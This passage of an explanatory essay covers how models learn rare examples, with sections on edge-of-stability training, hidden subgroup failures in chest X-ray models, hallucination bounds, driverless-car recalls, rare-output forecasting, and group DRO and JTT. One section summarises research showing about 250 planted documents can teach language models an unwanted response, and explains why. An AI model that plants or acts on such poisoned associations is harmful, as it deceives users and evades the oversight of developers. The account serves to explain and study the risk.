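### Which examples gain at the edge

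In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) measured how training at the edge affects different kinds of examples. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error. They tracked four groups of 50 images from this set.

| Group | How the researchers chose or made it | Effect of staying at the edge |
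|---|---|---|
| Typical images | Close to the average image of their class | Slower learning |
| Boundary images | Neighbors split about evenly between the classes | Slower learning |
| Shifted images | Typical images moved far away from the other class, with correct labels | Faster learning |
| Mislabeled images | Typical images with the wrong label | Faster learning |

To isolate the effect of the edge, they split each training run in two when the sharpness first reached 200, the limit for their learning rate of 0.01. One branch continued unchanged. In the other, they halved the learning rate, which raised the limit to 400 and kept that branch away from the edge until its sharpness reached the new limit. The branches had the same parameters and data at the split, so any later difference came from the change in learning rate.

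A lower learning rate also slows training in general. The researchers allowed for this by comparing the branches at equal values of learning rate × number of updates. In any case, a general slowdown would tend to hurt every group, but the model learned typical and boundary images faster after the learning rate fell.

The shifted images had an advantage because they all differed from ordinary images in a similar way. When Kwag and colleagues ran a control experiment that moved the same images equally far, but each in its own random direction, the advantage mostly disappeared. The sum of 50 gradients of equal size is 50 times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about √50, or 7, times as long if they point in random directions, because most of each cancels out.

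A group of examples with a strong combined gradient can largely determine the direction in which the loss is sharpest. Self-stabilization acts mainly along that direction, so it reduces the loss on that group more than on the others. A lone outlier may therefore not benefit, even if it is far from ordinary examples, because no other examples reinforce its gradient.

With cross-entropy, the gain appeared only on the mislabeled images. The network soon gave the shifted images' correct labels a high probability, so their slopes shrank almost to zero. Their gradients still pointed in the sharpest direction but were too small to matter. A mislabeled truck looks like any other truck, so the network kept predicting "truck", and the slope for the recorded label stayed large. Training at the edge can therefore help a network fit wrong labels faster, as well as unusual but valid examples.

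The shifted images were artificial, and some had pixel values that no real photograph could have. The pattern was weaker in natural images. At the edge, images farther from the average of their class tended to have gradients closer to the sharpest direction, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Earlier in training, the correlation was −0.11.

The data and the network also affect which group gains. With cats and dogs, which are harder to tell apart, the boundary images gained most until the researchers moved the shifted images much farther away. With one convolutional network, the shifted and mislabeled images both gained, while with another the mislabeled images gained most.

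The effect weakened as the number of classes grew. On small ImageNet pictures, keeping training at the edge helped the shifted images when there were two or three classes, but with five or ten, every group did better after training left the edge. Kwag and colleagues think that with more classes, several sharp directions compete, so no single group benefits as clearly. They did not test Adam. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so these results are weak evidence about which examples would benefit from keeping its training at the edge.

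### A rare pattern that nothing contradicts

Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 planted documents were enough to teach language models an unwanted response. This held for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

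The mechanisms above suggest an explanation, though those experiments did not test it. When a pattern has its own parameters, rarity delays learning but does not change how many examples of the pattern are needed. In the toy problem, the parameter d affects only the exceptions, and at a learning rate of 0.5 its error halves about every 140 updates. With batches of ten, those updates include about 14 exceptions. If exceptions were ten times rarer, halving the error would take about 1,400 updates, which would again include about 14 exceptions.

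A planted association could behave like d if its cue appears almost nowhere outside the planted documents. Ordinary text would then produce little gradient against it, while the gradients from the planted documents would all point in a similar direction. With cross-entropy loss, those gradients would stay strong until the model had learned the response. A single association also takes up little capacity, unlike the 320,000 biographies that a small model failed to learn.

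If this is right, the number of examples should matter more than their share of the data only when the rest of the data neither supports nor contradicts them. Teaching a model that the past tense of "stay" is "stew" should be much harder, because every correct "stayed" would train the model against it. The number of wrong examples needed would then grow with the number of correct ones.

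## What this means for reliability on unusual cases

A high average score is weak evidence that a model will work on one unusual case. If it fails, the training set may have contained similar examples that the model never fitted, because they were too rare, conflicted with a common rule or took too much capacity. The model may instead have memorized those examples without learning anything that transfers to new ones. Or the training set may have contained nothing similar.

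The past-tense model can fail in all three ways. If slay–slew was in the training data and the model still produces "slayed", it never fitted the exception. If it gets sing–sang and drink–drank right but turns "shrink" into "shrinked", it memorized two verbs and missed the pattern they share. If it produces "treaded" and the data had no "trod" or anything like it, the model had nothing to learn from. Each error is a regular "-ed" form, but a developer can tell the causes apart by checking the training set.

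| Cause | Similar training examples | Accuracy on those examples | Accuracy on new cases like them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fitted | Present | Low | Low |
| Memorized without a transferable rule | Present | High | Low |
| No similar examples | Absent | Nothing to measure | Depends on whether a more general rule applies |

This check requires someone to know which examples count as similar, and often nobody has recorded that.

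### Subgroups hidden by an average

A model that fails on every member of a subgroup making up 2% of the cases can still score 98%.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a dangerous case of this in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The collection's labels include pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist looked through the mistakes of a standard image network and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in X-rays without a drain. The radiologist then labeled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

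| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive calls that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | Not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so doctors had already found and treated them. The model did much worse on untreated cases, which can be life-threatening and which a hospital would most want it to find.

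A drain is easy to see and enough to identify most of the positive images, so gradient starvation is a plausible explanation. But the radiologist labeled drains only in the test set, so we can't tell whether the network failed to fit the positive training images without drains or memorized them one by one.

The same researchers examined a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of those across the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of those that were hard to see. Neck fractures made up 13% of the total but, judging by these percentages, about 7 of the roughly 12 it missed.

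Rarity is only one reason a model does badly on a subgroup. In a third collection, of bone and joint X-rays labeled normal or abnormal, the model had an AUC of 0.91 overall. Its AUC was highest, at 0.98, on images showing metal hardware, which were only 11% of the cases. It was lowest, at 0.76, on degenerative joint disease, the most common of the three subgroups the researchers labeled, at 43%. Joint degeneration is harder to see on an X-ray than metal. The original labels also marked only about 60% of the images with degeneration as abnormal, so the model learned from many of its examples to ignore it.

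Finding such subgroups by hand takes a lot of expert time. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore tried grouping the test images automatically by the network's internal features and comparing error rates between the groups. This worked well for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. It didn't help for the bone X-rays, since hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

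*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why pneumothorax detectors perform differently for men and women, and concluded that the same drain shortcut explains a large part of the gap. The gap was statistically significant with the natural mix of drains, but not when the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both groups. An audit that compared only men and women would have found a real difference but probably led to the wrong remedy.

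Two papers from 2026 deal with subgroups that nobody has recorded. *Beyond Metadata* notes that methods for raising worst-group accuracy usually assume that someone can define the groups, and proposes a way to identify them when the records are incomplete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* describes a more basic problem with grouping images by a network's internal features. Training tends to remove details from those features that seem irrelevant to the label, such as how a particular machine takes its pictures. If one of those details causes the errors, it may be missing from the features, in which case grouping images by them won't reveal it.

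### What facts seen once say about facts never seen

Nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday, so a language model can't work out a birthday that its training text never mentioned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) estimate how many errors result from such arbitrary facts. They use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are about people whose birthdays appear only once, the singleton rate is 20%.

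It may seem odd that facts seen once should matter here, since a model could memorize them. They matter because they show how much is still missing. Suppose one person's birthday comes up with frequency p, and the training set has N examples. The chance that the training set lacks this birthday and the next question asks for it is

(1 − p)^N × p

The expected share of the training set taken up by a single appearance of this birthday is

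p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

For a rare birthday the two are almost identical, because 1 − p is close to 1. Adding them up over everyone shows that the singleton rate is close to the share of future questions about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

If the singleton rate is 20%, about 20% of questions concern birthdays that are not in the training data. A model that always answers has to guess these, and it is right once in 365 times. Its overall error rate is about 19.9%, even if it has memorized every birthday in the data. The real rate may well be higher, because models also fail to learn many facts that are in their training data.

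The theorem in the paper adds some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 × ln N)/√N − δ

E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. With 100 million training examples, the second and third terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% gives an error rate of at least about 18% minus δ. With a million examples, they subtract about 12 points, which lowers the bound to about 8% minus δ.

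The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers it rates as fairly likely and how often those answers occur. Kalai and colleagues argue that training with cross-entropy keeps δ small, because if it were large, simply scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss.

A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, because abstaining raises δ. Suppose the model answers from memory where it can and says "I don't know" to the other 20% of questions. It makes no errors, because "I don't know" is a valid response under the theorem. But the training text gives a date in those cases, so the model puts nearly all its probability on a response the text doesn't contain. That raises δ to about 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate. The bound therefore applies to a model that closely imitates its training text, as a language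 model does after its first stage of training. A developer can train it to abstain afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is then

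p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, so guessing a birthday loses almost 9 points on average.

### Measurements on rare words and concepts

Asking models about things that don't exist is one way to test whether they abstain when they should. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 plausible terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining pieces of real ones. They kept only those with no match in a text collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens, and counted any reply that did not abstain as a hallucination.

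Six widely used open models gave such replies 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The models differed widely, with average rates of 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. On a smaller set of invented terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly confirmed that a term existed in 2.8% of cases but explained its meaning in 35%. A question that assumes the concept exists seems to make an invented answer much more likely.

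Larger models did not always do better. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 explained the meaning of invented terms 26% of the time, while the 70-billion-parameter version did so 51% of the time. These models are all at least a generation behind the best ones available in late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. Jung and Gonen also noticed that web search often helps current products avoid explaining invented terms, because a search for such a term finds nothing.

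Their test also covered real but rare concepts, meaning those with at most 15 matches in the text collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate of abstaining on rare concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rate on nonexistent ones. The correlation between common and nonexistent concepts was only 0.322. So models seem to respond to rare concepts much as they do to invented ones. The comparison measures only how often the models abstained, not how many of their answers about rare concepts were wrong.

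*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant signs.

Rarity affects some abilities much more than others. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 small language models trained on 10 million or 100 million words. Each item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one made by swapping in a different word, and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Some items tested meaning, as in "The cat is sleeping on the mat" against "The boat is sleeping on the mat". Others tested the form of a word, or agreement, as in "The strategist analyzes" against "The strategists analyzes".

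| Drop in accuracy from the most common words to the rarest | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 31.9 points | 29.1 points |
| Word form | 19.9 points | 17.5 points |
| Agreement | 12.6 points | 7.9 points |

Guessing scores 50%, so a drop of 30 points removes most of what a model could have gained over guessing. A word's meaning is specific to that word, so a model has little evidence of it if the word appeared only once in training. But agreement follows a rule that the model can learn from thousands of other words. The rarest group in the agreement test even included forms that never appeared in the training text.

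The models may not need to know the rare word to get agreement right. Algayres and colleagues point out that many models split a plural such as "strategists" into a stem and a separate "-s". The model can then apply the rule to the "-s", which is extremely common. A general rule still carries over to a rare case here, but it works because the rare word contains a familiar part.

### A recall with no stated cause

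Some of the best public records of failures in unusual situations come from driverless cars, because US law requires companies to report safety defects. In July 2026 Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the recall filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists 13 such events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

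The filing does not show that a lack of rare training examples caused these events. It doesn't mention training data, and the space for the cause of the defect is blank. Elsewhere it gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Too few training examples of construction zones could explain a failure to recognize one, but so could a faulty map or sensor. Wrong priorities could come from training or from hand-written rules.

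Another Waymo recall shows why a failure in an unusual situation is weak evidence of a training problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit in April 2026. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Although the situation was rare, the car recognized the hazard and still responded wrongly.

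Waymo updated the software on all cars affected by the construction-zone recall by June 29. In November it filed another recall, over closed freeway lanes (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). California had just barred Waymo's cars from freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo described the circumstances as unusual and said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. It is unclear whether the June update failed to fix the original fault or the later events came from a different one.

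### What a clean test can miss

Suppose a model fails once in every 10,000 uses, and a developer tests it on 1,000 randomly chosen cases. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. Even if the model passes this test, it would still fail about 100 times in a million uses.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 1,000 tests | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
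| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 1 |

The developer would need about 30,000 test cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the model fails once in 10,000 uses. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which still allows for up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

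Random testing is inefficient when all the failures come from one kind of input and someone suspects which kind. If a model always fails on a type of case that makes up 1 in 10,000 uses, a single test of that type reveals the problem. The pneumothorax audit used this approach when it scored the cases without drains separately. Targeted testing doesn't work for a kind of input that nobody has thought of. Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, recalled its 105 vehicles in July 2026 after one drove into heavy smoke at a fire. Zoox states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its review found no other event of this kind.

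Larger samples help only up to a point. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that if a behavior's probability is far below 1/n, then n random tests will almost always miss it. The result would look the same whether the probability was 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 100 billion billion. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of an OpenAI method that simulates real use before release. The method estimates common behaviors under realistic conditions but can't measure very rare ones.

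### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A pass or fail on each test case gives very little information. Language models sample their outputs at random, so a prompt that gave a safe answer once may still have a small chance of giving a bad one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure that chance for every test prompt, then use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

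The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Let p be the chance of bad behavior on the riskiest of n prompts. The method assumes that

−log p = A × n^(−b)

for some constants A and b, and fits them to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 10 has a chance of 10^−8 and the riskiest in 100 has a chance of 10^−6. The exponent has gone from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is 10^−4.5 for the riskiest in 1,000, about 0.0004 for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 0.003 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who had tested only 100 prompts would almost certainly have seen no bad outputs at all.

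The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against results from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest. The average error was still a factor of about 50.

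A forecast within a factor of ten can be enough to decide whether a model needs more work. But the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as real ones, and it depends on ten data points, so an unlucky test set can make the forecast inaccurate. Someone also has to name the behavior in advance and be able to recognize it. For most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes little compute but is only a stand-in for harmful answers in general.

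*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt. The researchers alter the model to give harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original is a thousandth as likely to give each of those answers. The estimate for the original is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. A thousand samples from the altered model would contain about 100 harmful answers to base this estimate on, while a thousand from the original would probably contain none.

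*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that one of these estimates can hide a real failure if it is too low, while one that is too high wastes effort on a false alarm. It argues that a score for comparing estimation methods should be able to penalize the two errors differently.

### Low average loss and rare disasters

How much this matters depends on how much harm a single failure can do. In *low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the easier case, where no single decision or small group of decisions matters very much, so people care only about average behavior over a long time. A developer can then accept the losses from the system's mistakes while retraining it on them. Unusual inputs need no special treatment, because the system will learn from them when they turn up.

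Christiano states the goal as a limit on the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always behaves as intended. Leaving out a constant factor, the limit is

ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up. If ρ is $10, k is 100 and T is a million, the limit is $1 million, or $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. SGD has a guarantee of this form when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. A neural network's loss isn't, and Christiano expects something similar to hold but doesn't prove it.

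If a single decision could cost $1 billion, the same formula would allow $100 trillion in losses over the first million decisions, so it no longer offers protection. Christiano calls this part of the problem "handling catastrophes" and says how to define it is less clear. Others call it the high-stakes setting.

Average error is a poor guide in that setting. Suppose one system makes a $1 mistake in every 100 uses, and another makes a $1 billion mistake in every million. The second is more accurate, at 99.9999% against 99%, but its expected cost is $1,000 per use, against one cent for the first. The usual training loss would also be lower for the second system, because it doesn't include the cost of a mistake. A test of 1,000 cases would almost certainly reveal no mistakes in the second system.

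A system can still be unsafe when each decision has low stakes. Christiano warns that a great deal of harm could build up through thousands of small decisions that nobody understands. Safety in low-stakes settings also depends on whether retraining fixes the failures. Waymo's closed-lane events were close to the low-stakes case because they caused no reported injuries, but cars were still entering closed lanes after an update meant to prevent it.

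One reply to the high-stakes argument is that a model doesn't need to have seen a disaster to avoid it, because general rules often carry over to new cases. There is good evidence that they do. The small language models in *LongTail-Swap* applied agreement rules to word forms they had never seen. Gu and colleagues trained models on a small fraction of all possible slope problems, and the models solved 60% of new ones. Similarly, a car that has learned to stop for obstacles may well stop for a kind that was never in its training data.

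The reply is strongest for rare cases that follow the ordinary rule. When a case is an exception, the better a model has learned the rule, the more reliably it will do the wrong thing. For example, a red light almost always means stop, so a model that has learned this well is more likely to stop when a police officer is waving traffic through. Saying "I don't know" could serve as a general rule for such cases, but the models that explained invented terms show that it doesn't carry over dependably.

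The reply also has to meet a very high standard when mistakes are disastrous. In the best result from *LongTail-Swap*, accuracy on agreement was 7.9 points lower for the rarest words than for the most common ones. That is a modest drop for a language test, but in a system where one error in a million is too many, the same drop would mean about 79,000 extra errors per million rare cases.

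## Ways to make training attend to rare cases

A rare kind of case makes up only a small share of the average loss, so if a developer cares about it more than that, the simplest remedy is to give its examples more weight. Reweighting does this by multiplying an example's loss, and therefore its gradient, by a chosen number. Oversampling does it by drawing the example more often.

In the toy problem, a weight of 99 on each of the 10 exceptions gives them together the same share of the average loss as the 990 ordinary examples. In the version where the parameter d affects only the exceptions, with a learning rate of 0.5 and all the weights scaled to average 1, d then passes 0.5 after 7 updates instead of about 140. The exceptions' share of the loss is 50 times as large, but d reaches 0.5 only about 20 times as fast, because the exceptions now also raise c, which leaves less of their error for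 d to correct. In the version with a single constant, the weights change the final value of c from 0.01 to 0.5. The squared error falls from 0.98 to 0.25 on the exceptions but rises from 0.0001 to 0.25 on everything else. Reweighting avoids this trade-off only if the model can fit both groups at once.

Oversampling has the same expected gradient as reweighting but less noise. With a weight of 99 and batches of ten, nine batches in ten contain no exception, and the tenth changes the parameters a lot. With oversampling, about half of each batch consists of exceptions. Either way, the model learns from the same ten examples over and over, so any error or chance detail in them also counts 99 times.

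### When weights stop mattering

A network with enough capacity can fit the ordinary examples and the exceptions perfectly, and weights then have little left to decide. Suppose a classifier has to separate ordinary examples at position 0 on a line from exceptions at position 1. Its score is a × (x − m), where m is the boundary and a is the steepness. Let w be the total weight of the exceptions divided by that of the ordinary examples. Once the classifier is confident, the cross-entropy loss is about e^(−a × m) on an ordinary example and e^(−a × (1 − m)) on an exception, and the weighted loss is lowest at

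m = ½ − ln(w) / (2a)

With w = 99, the boundary is at 0.27 when a is 10, which leaves a wide margin for the exceptions. But a steeper score always lowers the loss further, so a keeps growing. When a reaches 100, the boundary is at 0.48, close to the midpoint, where it would eventually end up whatever the weight.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same fading in real networks. They trained a classifier on images of 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs the share of test images classified as dogs showed no clear relation to them. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of this fading.

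Weight decay partly restored the influence of the example weights, but dropout did not. The formula suggests that decay should help, because it stops a from growing. The effect of an example weight of 99 then depends on the decay strength, which developers probably chose for other reasons.

The effect of the weights fades slowly. A language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs needed more than 100 before its predictions settled. Weights should therefore still affect models that are trained on their data about once.

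Removing common examples had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but reweighting them did not. Removal can waste a lot of data, though. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images, and its smallest group has 56. Cutting all four groups to that size would leave 224 images.

### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

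A fixed weight is a guess about how much help a group needs. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training to minimize the loss of whichever group has the highest. Someone first has to sort every training example into a group. In the version by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, each update has four steps:

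1. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(s × loss), where s is a small step size.
3. Rescale the weights of all the groups so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the parameters using the example's gradient times its group's weight.

If s is 0.01, one group might have a steady loss of 2 and another a steady loss of 0.1. After 100 draws from each, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's will have grown by a factor of about 6.7.

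The Waterbirds dataset has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes generating extra images for small groups, lists 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network can classify most of the training images correctly from the background alone.

With the usual settings, group DRO did no better than standard training on CelebA, where both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Both methods had fitted nearly every training example, so the loss was near zero in every group and group DRO had no high-loss group to favor. The networks had memorized the rare examples without learning to classify new ones reliably.

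Sagawa and colleagues fixed this by making a perfect fit impossible. On Waterbirds, they raised the weight decay to 10,000 times its usual strength. Standard training then left the rare cases unfitted, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO still had to fit them, and its worst-group accuracy reached 84.6%. Stopping training early worked about as well. The table shows the best worst-group accuracies they found in a wider search over settings.

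| Benchmark | Standard training | Upweighting small groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. Fixed upweighting did worse than standard training on MultiNLI, apparently because it favored the rare group too heavily over the others. There may be no fixed weights that lead to group DRO's solution. Suppose a model can have losses of 0 and 1 on two examples, in either order, or 0.6 on both. Whatever the weights, one of the uneven solutions has a weighted average of at most 0.5, so minimizing that average never gives 0.6 on both.

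Group DRO adds less than 5% to the computation in each epoch, but it can need many more epochs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared it with deep feature reweighting, which keeps a trained network's features fixed and fits only a new classifier on balanced data (*ProME*, 2026). Group DRO usually gave better results, but it often took several hundred epochs, and sometimes over a thousand, while deep feature reweighting took a few.

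A lower group loss doesn't always mean better answers. In a text-labeling task in *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard DRO had a lower average group loss than ordinary fine-tuning, but its two main accuracy scores were 2.11 and 1.35 points lower.

The method also protects only the groups that someone has defined. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that, for any division of the data into groups, omitting at least one of the groups makes group DRO either pointless or potentially harmful. It is pointless if standard training already minimizes the worst-group loss among the remaining groups. It is potentially harmful if group DRO could choose a solution that does worse than standard training on the omitted group.

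### Training twice

Just Train Twice, or JTT (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), avoids the work of sorting the training set. It trains an ordinary model for a limited time, lists the training examples that model gets wrong, and then trains a second model with the listed examples repeated many times per epoch. The first model's training has to stop early, because a fully trained model would get every training example right and the list would be empty.

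On Waterbirds, the list included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up only 19.1% of the list, which implies that it held roughly 257 images. More than half of the list was waterbirds on water, which fit the background rule but belong to the rarer class. Leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Which images were chosen within each group hardly mattered, since swapping each listed image for a random one from the same group lowered that accuracy by only 0.7 points.

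JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across four benchmarks, it closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO, while lowering average accuracy by a mean of 4.2 points. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the list every 10 epochs instead of every 50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 88.6% to 77.1%.

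JTT needs no group labels for training, but it needs them on held-out data to choose its settings. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than with standard training. A small labeled set can be enough, at least on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with 119 held-out images and 76.0% with half as many.

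Gourabathina and colleagues found the same weakness on hospital records of heart patients, where, without group labels, JTT did substantially worse than standard training. Their method finds the directions in a network's features where its low-confidence errors concentrate, and corrects the output only along those directions. Without group labels, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. The gain over standard training was 6.1 points on intensive-care records but only 0.9 on the heart patients' records.

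### Results in 2026

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most recent comparisons and presents a method, POTER, that chooses weights by comparing training examples with held-out examples from the minority groups, rather than by using the loss. Within each class, POTER matches the training examples to the held-out ones so that the total penalty is as small as possible, where the penalty for a match grows with the distance between the two examples in a pretrained network's features. Each training example then gets a number f, which measures how fast the total penalty would rise if that example had more weight. The example's weight is proportional to e^(−f/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are.

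The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. LEIA is an earlier method from Gourabathina's group.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 62.6% (97.3%) | 47.7% (94.9%) | 58.6% (92.1%) |
| JTT | Held-out data | 83.8% (89.3%) | 81.5% (88.1%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Group DRO | Training and held-out data | 90.6% (92.7%) | 89.3% (92.6%) | 69.0% (89.9%) |
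| LEIA | Held-out data | 90.7% (93.3%) | 85.0% (95.2%) | 72.9% (90.9%) |
| POTER | Held-out data | 90.9% (92.7%) | 90.4% (91.2%) | 71.0% (89.9%) |

The best worst-group score on Waterbirds has barely changed since group DRO reached 91.4% in 2019, but newer methods need less labeling to reach about that score. Waterbirds contains mislabeled images, which may account for some of the remaining errors.

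### Learning slow features sooner

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, changes the update itself. It takes a small step uphill, in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient at (old parameters + ρ × uphill direction)

Here ρ is the length of the uphill step. Each update needs two gradients, so training costs about twice as much.

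*Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) compares SAM with gradient descent on a small network that can learn two features. The strong feature has strength 1 and appears in 90% of the examples, and the weak one has strength 0.2 and appears in all of them. A neuron's gradient for a feature is proportional to the feature's frequency, the cube of its strength and the square of the neuron's current response to it. If a neuron starts with a response of 0.1 to each feature, the gradient for the strong feature is about 112 times as large as the gradient for the weak one. SAM's uphill step of 0.02 changes almost only the response to the strong feature, which falls from 0.1 to 0.08. At that point, the ratio is only about 72.

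SAM and gradient descent both still learn the strong feature first. The paper proves that, early in training, the gap between the network's responses to the two features is smaller with SAM than with gradient descent after the same number of updates. This alone is weak evidence that SAM helps the network learn the weak feature, because a method that learned everything more slowly would also have a smaller gap. The experiment gives stronger evidence, because late in training the network's response to the weak feature became larger with SAM than with gradient descent.

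Nguyen and colleagues then looked for a way to get the same benefit with less computation. Their method, USEFUL, trains a network for a few epochs and splits each class into two clusters according to the network's outputs. It duplicates every example in the cluster with the higher average loss and starts training again. In CIFAR-10, the duplicated images tended to show small, partly hidden or ambiguous objects. The duplicates added 30% to 60% to the original data, so the main training run took 1.3 to 1.6 times as much computation as usual, still less than SAM.

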